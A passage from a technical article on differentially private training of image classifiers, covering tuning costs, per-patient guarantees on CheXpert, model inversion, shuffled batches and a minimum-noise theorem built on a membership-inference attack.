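Both columns assume that the owner publishes every trial, though only the best model matters. Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke found a method that loses less privacy. The owner randomly chooses the number of trials and the settings for each one, drawing the settings from a fixed list, and releases only the best result. The privacy loss then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of trials. However, the proof doesn't hold if earlier results influence later choices, which rules out most tuning by hand and most automatic search tools.

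An owner without similar public data to tune on can use sensible default settings instead. If tuning uses the private images, Ponomareva and colleagues ask for two guarantees, one for the final run and a weaker one that also covers the tuning.

The practical risk from tuning is probably much smaller than these numbers suggest. Papernot and Steinke showed that the chosen settings can reveal outliers, but in small support vector machines rather than deep models. Ponomareva and colleagues still consider private training of the released model the most important step.

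### One image or one person

An ε for single images gives a much weaker guarantee to someone who contributed several. The earlier limits for groups of similar images also apply to a person's images, so at a 0.1% false alarm rate, the highest possible chance of detecting that person rises from 4% with one image to 85% with three. CheXpert has more than three X-rays per patient on average, so an ε of 8 per X-ray may do little to hide whether a typical patient was in the data. Duplicates of an image weaken the guarantee in the same way.

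An owner can protect whole patients by keeping a single X-ray per patient. This makes CheXpert 3.5 times smaller, so at the same ε and number of steps, the noise per weight is 3.5 times larger. Another way is to average the gradients of a patient's X-rays before clipping, as De and colleagues' recipe does with augmented copies of an image. The noise is just as large, but each patient's gradient uses all of their images.

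Even a perfect guarantee for single images does not cover everything people might call a privacy breach. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, tested a model inversion attack on a face classifier. The attacker queries the classifier repeatedly and adjusts a synthetic picture until it represents one class. The attack succeeded 73% of the time on the unprotected classifier. DP-SGD lowered this to about 21%, but with an accuracy of only 61.7%. Their own method, which smooths the classifier's answers, kept 98.4% accuracy at the same attack success rate.

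The comparison favours their method because DP-SGD limits what a network learns from one record, but a picture of a class reflects all of the class's records. In face recognition a class is usually one person, so an owner worried about this attack would have to protect all of a person's images together.

### Shuffled batches

De and colleagues say that their code, like most training code, shuffles the dataset, although they calculate the privacy loss as if batches were sampled at random. Ertan and van Dijk explain that shuffling remains common because random sampling requires random access to the data, which is slow when the data do not fit in memory, and produces batches of varying size, which are awkward to handle in standard software.

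Ponomareva and colleagues advise anyone who shuffles the training data to report a second guarantee that doesn't rely on batches being random. The average ImageNet image is used 920 times at σ = 2.5. If an attacker knew exactly which steps used it, μ would be √920/2.5 ≈ 12.1 and ε would be about 138. The same calculation gives an ε of about 34 for the CIFAR-10 recipe.

The true ε for shuffled training is probably much closer to 8 at this noise level. With σ = 2.5, a single use of an image is hard to detect, and shuffling still hides which step of each pass used it. At Rényi order 2, the privacy loss of one shuffled pass is within about 0.1% of that of one randomly sampled pass. This is not a proof, because order 2 gives little information about the rare outcomes that determine ε at a small δ.

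At lower noise, the difference between shuffling and random sampling can be serious. Lynn Chua and colleagues showed that shuffling can give weaker provable guarantees. A newer approach, which assigns each image independently to a random batch, is almost as convenient as shuffling and has much better privacy accounting.

### A minimum amount of noise

Ertan and van Dijk's 2026 theorem, which requires σ to be at least 1/√(2 ln M) for one shuffled pass of M steps, comes from a simple attack:

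1. The attacker knows the clipped gradients of all the other images and subtracts them from each noisy sum.
2. The attacker measures what is left along the direction of the target image's gradient, in units of the noise. This gives M numbers. If the target was absent, they are all pure noise. If it was present, one of them is larger by 1/σ on average.
3. The attacker says that the image was present if the largest number exceeds 1/σ.

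If M numbers are pure noise, their maximum averages at most √(2 ln M), which is about 3.8 for the 1,250 steps of an ImageNet pass with batches of 1,024. When σ is 0.26, the target's shift is also about 3.8, so it starts to stand out. Direct calculation gives the attack a false-alarm rate of about 9% and a miss rate of about 45%. These add up to roughly 55%, compared with 100% for blind guessing. The attack improves as the noise decreases.

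The theorem assumes that the target's gradient has the full length C, that M divides N exactly, and that the attacker sees every update of a single pass. Under random sampling, the image is not sampled at all during the pass about 37% of the time, and then it has no effect on the updates. This weakens the result, but some attack still has both error rates at about 36% or lower.

For M = 1,250 and σ below the threshold, the theorem proves only that ε is at least about 0.96, a value Ponomareva and colleagues would count as strong privacy. The evidence of serious leakage comes from a separate numerical accountant for shuffled training, which Ertan and van Dijk ran at the threshold itself. For ImageNet, it gives an ε of at least 24.6 after one pass over the data and at least 268 after 25 passes.

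They also trained networks with the minimum noise, and accuracy dropped sharply. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, a ResNet-18 fell from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25 passes through the training data. With batches of 4,096, the minimum σ was higher, at 0.45, but accuracy fell only from 54.5% to 48.3%. The noise per weight is σ/B, so it was about 20 times smaller with the larger batches.

The threshold does not limit the best current recipes. The ImageNet recipe uses batches of 16,384 and takes about 78 steps per pass, so its minimum σ is 0.34. The 39.2% record run used batches of 32,768 and took about 39 steps per pass, so its minimum is 0.37. Both used σ = 2.5. De and colleagues reached 79.5% on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 and σ = 3, almost seven times the minimum for that batch size. The theorem mainly rules out private training with small batches and very little noise. Ertan and van Dijk leave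 extending it to many passes as an open problem.
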